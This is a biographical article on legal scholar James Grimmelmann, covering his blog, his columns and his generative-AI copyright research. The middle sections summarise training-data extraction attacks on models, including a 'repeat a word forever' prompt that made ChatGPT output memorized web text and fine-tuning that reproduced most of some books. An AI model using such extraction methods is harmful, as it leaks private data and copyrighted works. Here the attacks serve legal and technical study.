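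Grimmelmann bought the Laboratorium's domain name in March 2000 and started posting that May. He recalls in *About the Lab* that he had never heard the word "weblog" and didn't know he was writing one. In *Origin Story*, he writes that publishing a post gave him a satisfaction that his programming work at Microsoft did not. He considers his early posts about law terrible and keeps them online "out of honesty, not out of pride".

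Keeping them online has taken some effort. Grimmelmann lists five systems in *Colophon* and explains in *Posts about the Laboratorium itself* why he gave up on each of the first four. He began by writing posts by hand in XML and turning them into web pages with a program that barely worked and that he couldn't maintain. From 2002 to 2003 he ran the blog as a wiki, which he calls an unfortunate experiment. Then he moved to Movable Type, a blogging program with a friendly web interface. It ran on his own server, so he expected to be able to use it indefinitely. But its maker turned to business customers and paid subscriptions, and without continuing support he had more and more trouble with spam and security.

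In 2015 Grimmelmann moved his blog to Tumblr, partly because he had found a beautiful design for it and partly because a billion-dollar company looked like a safe host. By 2022 he estimated that Tumblr was worth perhaps one percent of what Yahoo had paid for it, and it had hardly improved technically since he joined. He had been planning to leave for some time, and Elon Musk's expected purchase of Twitter finally prompted him to do it, because he intended to take a long break from Twitter if the purchase went through.

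Grimmelmann now uses Jekyll, an open-source program that builds the site on his own computer, much as his first scripts did. It stores each post in a simple text format. He expects Jekyll to fail eventually too, but he can then move the text files elsewhere.

He concludes that knowledge doesn't survive by itself and that people have to keep copying and maintaining it: "In every generation, you must retell the stories and transcribe the manuscripts." On this view, moving his archives from server to server helps preserve them.

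His own archive only partly fits that view. He imported the posts from 2015 onwards into Jekyll but left the older ones as they were, and he admits they have many glitches. The old posts are still readable, probably because static web pages need little software, so a simple format may do as much for preservation as regular copying.

### Leaving Facebook for the blog

Grimmelmann also returned to blogging when he moved to Tumblr. He had stopped using Facebook in July 2014, while writing about the emotional-contagion experiment. In the 2015 relaunch post, he explained that knowing what Facebook did to its users for science made him uncomfortably aware of what it did the rest of the time to hold their attention and sell them things. He said he didn't object to being a subject himself.

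Michelle Meyer had pointed to the same everyday practices in the experiment's defence, but Grimmelmann took them as a reason to leave.

He missed the pictures of his friends' children, but after a few weeks he mostly felt relieved to be away from the news on Facebook, where he would log in to unwind and end up annoyed. He described Facebook and Twitter as loud and exciting and blogging as slow and calm, and announced that he was going back to the social media of about 2004. In 2026, however, he was posting on Bluesky, a Twitter-like service.

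### What he posts

Much of the blog is professional. Grimmelmann uses it to announce articles and new editions, as he did with *Information Property* in July 2025, and to post live notes on events. In 2024 he posted notes on the GenLaw workshop on generative AI and law, which he attended online, including notes on Kyle Lo's talk about how developers select data for language models. He also posts about whatever else interests him. In 2025 he wrote about a gruesome revenge scene in an Elizabethan novel, and in January 2026 he suggested that knowledge might not be a philosophically important concept.

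Since July 2025 he has also posted his opinions on universities' dealings with the Trump administration. Grimmelmann (2025), in *Columbia's Capitulation*, argued that Columbia had betrayed its mission by accepting a settlement that affected its admissions, hiring and teaching, and pledged to do no more work for it, such as speaking at its conferences or reviewing for its journals. Grimmelmann (2026), in *Northwestern and Cornell*, extended the pledge to Northwestern. He thought the agreement signed by Cornell, his own employer, was less harmful because it did not significantly compromise academic freedom, but he called the $30 million it would pay the government "protection money". Binkley (2025), in *Cornell University to pay $60M in deal with Trump administration*, reported that Cornell's president, Michael Kotlikoff, defended the deal as upholding academic freedom and restoring more than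 $250 million in research funding. In May 2026 Grimmelmann criticised Cornell's trustees over an inquiry into an incident in which Kotlikoff had backed his car into a student. He believed Kotlikoff's statement that he hadn't known anyone was there, but complained that the trustees had not addressed whether the president acted properly. Grimmelmann (2026), in *Nonfeasance, Misfeasance, and Malfeasance*, proposed a general test in August, under which a university may discipline academics for not doing their jobs, for doing them badly in the judgment of scholars in the field, or for seriously interfering with its work, but not just for doing something else as well.

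### Columns for computer scientists

Grimmelmann also writes for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computing, and sits on the board of its opinion section. He published a column there in 2013 on what to do about Google, and in May 2024 he began a series on the law of online speech. Its subjects have included age-verification laws, officials' social-media accounts and, in September 2025, the Take It Down Act, a federal law against posting intimate images without consent.

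The fourth column in the series, *The TikTok Ban and Its Consequences*, appeared in May 2025. Congress had given TikTok's Chinese parent company 270 days to sell the app or lose access to the US market. Grimmelmann explains that the statute forbids American companies to carry the app in their stores or host its data, but doesn't forbid TikTok itself to do anything. The companies can be fined up to $5,000 for each user who gets access as a result. TikTok had 170 million American users, so in theory the fines could reach $850 billion.

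The government justified the law by arguing that China might use TikTok's recommendations to manipulate public opinion and might use the app to collect data on Americans. TikTok replied that the law violated the First Amendment. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, avoided the question of manipulation, and found the concern about data sufficient to justify the law.

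Grimmelmann calls this in one sense the best news privacy advocates had received from the Court in years, because the Court had previously struck down privacy laws on free-speech grounds. But he worries about how readily the justices accepted the government's national security claims. TikTok had suggested milder measures, such as a privacy law for all platforms or a requirement to keep Americans' data in the United States, but the Court deferred to Congress's judgment that these wouldn't be enough. The Court had been more sceptical in 1971, when it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He concludes that a future government could cite national security to shut down a channel of communication for partisan reasons.

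The TikTok law is an imperfect example of that danger, since both parties voted for it and it let the company avoid a ban by selling. The column did not settle the app's future. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute treats that question as settled by a divestiture, but criticises the ruling for what it calls a "dangerously flawed understanding of social media".

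## Cornell Tech and the turn to generative AI

In 2016 Grimmelmann left Maryland for a joint post at Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School, where he later received his named chair. He also directs the Cornell Tech Research Lab for Applied Law and Technology, or CTRL-ALT. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* discloses that the lab has received money from Microsoft for a project on platform regulation. Much of his research at Cornell has been on generative AI, systems that are trained on large collections of text, images or other works and produce new material on request.

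### Two essays from before the chatbots

In 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he argued against treating computers as authors in "There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work". In his view, calling a program an author does no practical good, because a program can't own anything and some person will end up with the copyright anyway. He also saw nothing special about computer-generated works, since people write the programs and decide what to do with them.

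The other essay, "Copyright for Literate Robots", was about copying by machines that "read". Courts had mostly excused copies that stayed inside a computer and that no person looked at, such as the scans behind Google Books. Grimmelmann found this odd, because a legal system meant to serve human readers was treating robots better than people.

Generative AI complicates that rule because it produces works that people see, and these sometimes closely resemble works it was trained on.

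### GenLaw

Grimmelmann's main collaborators on generative AI have been two computer scientists he overlapped with at Cornell. Katherine Lee was a doctoral student there and also worked at Google DeepMind, and A. Feder Cooper finished a Cornell doctorate in 2024. The three presented an early version of their first article on the subject at a privacy law conference in 2023. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a blog post announcing the draft, Grimmelmann called himself "the law-talking guy" and said that every paragraph contained something at least one of them had learned while writing it.

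Lee and Cooper also co-founded the GenLaw Center, which lists Grimmelmann as a researcher. It held workshops at a large machine-learning conference in July 2023 and July 2024, and another in Washington in April 2024. The supporters included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so some of the money came from companies whose legal position the researchers were analysing.

The workshops brought machine-learning researchers together with lawyers and regulators. The first produced a report, and GenLaw also published a glossary. In his notes on the 2024 workshop, in the blog's *2024 archives*, Grimmelmann recorded the researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah saying that most people in language processing think of copyright as a ban on verbatim copying, though the law covers much more. Another team had studied how to stop image generators from drawing copyrighted characters, which they will do even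 for a prompt as vague as "Italian plumber". Rewriting the user's prompt worked about 50% of the time, and also giving the system the character's name as something to avoid raised the success rate to about 85%.

### One photograph in the supply chain

In their first article together, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give no single answer to whether generative AI infringes copyright. They divide the technology into eight linked stages, which they call the generative-AI supply chain. Different people may control different stages, and each stage may need a separate legal defence.

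A photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz shows how this works. Researchers found that they could get a near-copy of it out of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Suppose that the photographer never gave permission:

1. The photographer takes the picture and owns the copyright, which makes the photographer the likely plaintiff.
2. Someone stores it as a digital file, with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".
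3. A curator includes it in a training dataset. For Stable Diffusion this was LAION, a separate organisation from the model's developer.
4. The developer uses the dataset to train a model, which is a very large set of numbers that the training process adjusts. If the model has memorized the photograph, the model may itself be a copy.
5. Somebody else downloads the model and trains it further for a special purpose. This is fine-tuning, and it may involve copying whatever the first model had memorized.
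6. A company builds the model into a service with a convenient interface. Stability AI's was a website called DreamStudio. A service like this can refuse some prompts and block some outputs.
7. A user types "Ann Graham Lotz" and gets a grainy, slightly shifted version of the photograph.
8. The developer adjusts the system using people's ratings of its output, a process called alignment. It could use this stage to discourage copying, and it will often have started before releasing anything.

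Even at the seventh stage, it isn't obvious who made the copy. The authors' GenLaw summary of the article gives three possible answers. The user may be responsible, with the service as a passive tool like a web host. The service may be responsible, with the user like someone who unwittingly buys a pirated book. Or they may be partners, like a patron who commissions a copy of a painting and the artist who paints it. The authors think the answer depends on the prompt, the system and how the company markets it.

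A court would also have to decide which similarities matter. The photographer did not create Lotz's face or hairstyle, so the comparison would depend on choices such as lighting, framing and focus.

Other outputs resemble no single training image. The authors asked for a picture of an archaeologist and got a man with stubble, a brown jacket and a shoulder pouch who looked a lot like Indiana Jones, although the prompt didn't mention him. The image might infringe the copyright in the character. When they asked for an "ice princess", they got women with flowing hair and ice crystals who looked a bit like Elsa from *Frozen*. But copyright doesn't protect the standard features of a genre, even if the *Frozen* films helped make some of them standard.

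The article then sets out what courts might do, from imposing no liability to treating whole models as infringing. In between, they could hold companies liable only for outputs, or require them to act on complaints. The authors don't choose among these, so a reader won't learn whether a particular company is breaking the law. The example supports their caution, because LAION, Stability AI and the user each did something different with the photograph, and a ruling on one wouldn't settle whether the others are liable.

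### The New York Times lawsuit

On 27 December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its complaint included examples in which GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was given the start of a *Times* article and reproduced hundreds of words of the rest with only small changes. One of the articles was an investigation of New York's taxi industry.

Grimmelmann and the journalist Timothy B. Lee responded in 2024 with an article in Ars Technica, "Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI". They warned that AI researchers had misunderstood copyright, partly because judges tolerate some small-scale, non-commercial copying that they would not accept from a large business. They added that a service can lose in court even if it is useful and seems fair to many people, as the music site MP3.com did. If publishers could sell licences for training data,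 it would also be harder to argue that unlicensed training did them no harm. Grimmelmann and Lee still expected judges to hesitate before shutting down a service that tens of millions of people used.

Matthew Sag, a law professor whose work AI companies use in their defence, agreed that the suit was serious but thought the threat to the industry was smaller. In *A response to Lee and Grimmelmann*, he pointed out that fair use often covers copying on a large commercial scale, as with Google Books. He also thought the licensing argument was circular, because it assumes that owners have a right to charge for the use in question. In his view, copying should be fair if the public sees only facts, styles and other things that copyright doesn't protect. He admitted that this defence "begins to unravel" if models memorize works and deliver them to users.

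So a good deal depended on whether GPT-4 had memorized the articles in the *Times* examples. Sag guessed that it had instead looked them up on the Internet, which would be easy to fix. That guess doesn't fit well with OpenAI's reply. The company accused the *Times* of telling the model to regurgitate or of picking its examples from many attempts, and called regurgitation "a rare bug" that it was working to eliminate.

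In 2025 the court refused to dismiss the newspaper's claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to its articles, which let the claim proceed but didn't decide whether it was right. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending suits over generative AI and copyright. They also report that two federal judges in California held in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, although one stressed how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered of harm to their market. A Delaware court rejected the same defence for a legal research company that had trained its product on a competitor's material to compete with it.

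### What it means for a model to memorize

Lawyers on both sides of these cases used "memorize" loosely. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) offered a definition with four conditions. Someone must be able to get the material out of the model itself, it must be almost identical to the original, it must amount to a substantial part of the original, and the original must be one particular item in the training data.

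The Lotz photograph meets all four conditions, but a picture someone made with ChatGPT of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford does not. The model had clearly learned what Darth Vader looks like, but it can't have memorized such a picture because there were none in its training data. The picture might still infringe the copyright in the character.

The definition covers what a model contains, and the essay uses other terms for what it outputs. *Regurgitation* is when a model produces a near-exact copy, whether or not anyone intended it. *Extraction* is when a user intentionally gets the model to produce such a copy. OpenAI described the *Times* examples as misuse by someone who had set out to extract them. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the *Times* should sue the toothpick company, since someone could find the day's lead article on a toothpick by measuring it precisely enough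 and translating the measurements into English.

Cooper and Grimmelmann answer by asking where the information comes from. In the toothpick example, it is all in the instructions for measuring and translating, and the right instructions would produce any text. They make the same point with ChatGPT, which repeated the opening monologue of *Star Trek* when they gave it the text and asked it to repeat it. It also repeated a parody they had written about spices and a diner, which was almost certainly not in its training data. Neither result is evidence of memorization, since the words were in the prompt.

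But the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" doesn't contain a photograph. Many pictures would have suited it, and the model produced one that was in its training data. In another case, a team led by Google DeepMind told ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while it stopped and began to produce other text, some of it copied from web pages unrelated to poems. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand pieces of training data for about $200. The data must have been in the model, because it couldn't have come from anywhere else.

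The authors then argue that the model is legally a copy of the photograph, because the Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Nobody can find the photograph by inspecting the model's numbers, but the same is true of a film on a hard drive, and the drive is still a copy of the film. The statute also covers methods of getting the work out that someone invents later. The papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in the year 79 have always contained their texts, even though scholars have only recently begun to read them.

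Cooper and Grimmelmann don't say whether these copies infringe. The owner may have licensed the work, or the copying may be fair use. They think fair use is a better defense for a model than denying that it contains a copy. They also can't say how often ordinary users receive memorized text, because the companies have most of the data. A company can put filters around a model to keep copies from reaching users, but the old cases on internal copying will help the company only if the copies stay internal.

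Their claim that a memorizing model is a copy is open to dispute. Lemley and Cooper have since predicted that courts will adopt a narrower rule, finding a copy in a model only where the work is straightforward to extract. A memorized work that nobody yet knows how to extract would count as a copy under the 2024 essay but probably not under this rule. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a London court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. By the summer of 2026, no American court had decided whether a memorizing model is a copy.

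### Does memorization defeat fair use?

Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to be widely read, took up the question that Cooper and Grimmelmann had left open. Its *On Memorization*, published in May 2026, accepts their definition and their view that every model memorizes something. It argues that memorization alone shouldn't defeat fair use, because courts have allowed even complete copies for some purposes, such as thumbnail images in a search engine and whole Grateful Dead posters in a history book. It also argues that a stray passage from a novel doesn't compete with the novel, any more than a Google Books snippet does.

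The comparison with snippets works for stray passages, but researchers have extracted much more than that. The post discusses a study in which researchers fine-tuned commercial models and got them to reproduce more than 80% of the text of some books. Google, by contrast, permanently blocked one page in ten and one snippet on each remaining page so that nobody could piece a book together. But few readers would fine-tune a language model to avoid buying a novel. A court would want to know how much an ordinary user can get, and Cooper and Grimmelmann said nobody outside the companies could measure that.

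Authors Alliance goes further and welcomes memorization, because people can make more things with a model that retains more. It wants strong legal protection for private, non-commercial uses. It also quotes a later article by Sag, who wrote in 2024 that reducing memorization to trivial levels was hard but possible. Sag now calls memorization a stubborn problem, because most ways of reducing it would also make models worse at learning things nobody objects to.

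### Language models as judges

Grimmelmann's other recent subject is judges' use of these systems. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, described asking language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and he later did the same with "physically restrained". The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman tested models on contract disputes. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave entire case files to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked it to write the opinions. Lee and colleagues note that in one case Claude proposed that the First Amendment status of an official's social-media post should depend on how many likes it got.

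The case for using models this way is fairly strong. They were trained on far more examples of ordinary usage than any judge has read, they may be free of some human biases, and they are cheap enough for someone who can't afford experts on the meaning of a contract.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply that the models are not yet fit for judges to use. They re-examined the proponents' own examples and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. A method is unreliable if small changes to the prompt or the system reverse the answer. They compare the proponents' method to surveying one person with questions made up on the spot.

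Their second objection, which would apply even if the answers never changed, is that a model's prediction of the next word may not measure what a contract term means to the people who use it. In the same way, a perfectly run survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would measure their beliefs about the temperature of the sun, not the temperature itself. They also reject the argument, sometimes made by proponents, that the answers must be sound because they are persuasive. They think the experiments show that a machine can produce convincing legal prose without doing any legal reasoning. They have no such objection to computer code, which people value for what it does, and they can imagine models drafting contracts or briefs under supervision.

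The first objection may not last. The experiments they discuss date mostly from 2024, models have improved a great deal since then, and anyone can check for consistency by asking the same question many times in different words. The second is harder to test, and it may apply to judges as well. They write that judges' opinions command respect because the opinions work forward from the legal materials to a conclusion. But the legal realists argued a century ago that judges often decide first and find the reasons afterwards. If the realists were right, a written opinion is also imperfect evidence of how a judge reasoned.

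### A new mission statement

All three projects focus more on what the law is and how the technology works than on what the law should be. In April 2026 Grimmelmann changed the description of his research to match. He had previously written that he studied how laws regulating software "affect freedom, wealth, and power". In *Mission Statement*, Grimmelmann (2026) now says he wants to clarify the legal, technical and conceptual aspects of his field's basic questions.

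He calls this a change of emphasis that had been under way for some time. Legal clarity, for him, mainly means clarity about doctrine, the rules courts apply to an issue. He takes doctrine "seriously but not literally", looking past differences in wording to the rule a court is trying to apply. He thinks many other people can write better about technology policy, while his ideas about the law itself are weird enough that nobody else will write them down. He also had a practical reason to change the old wording, which had led people to invite him to speak on sweeping policy questions that he felt other scholars could handle better.

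Cooper and Grimmelmann had already made the same distinction in their memorization essay. They asked readers who disliked its consequences to argue either that its reading of the law was wrong or that the law should change, and not to dispute the technical facts because they were inconvenient.

Generative AI also moved from third place to first on the list of topics, ahead of content moderation. The list does not include class actions and research ethics, which he worked on during the Google Books and Facebook disputes and describes as "one-offs".
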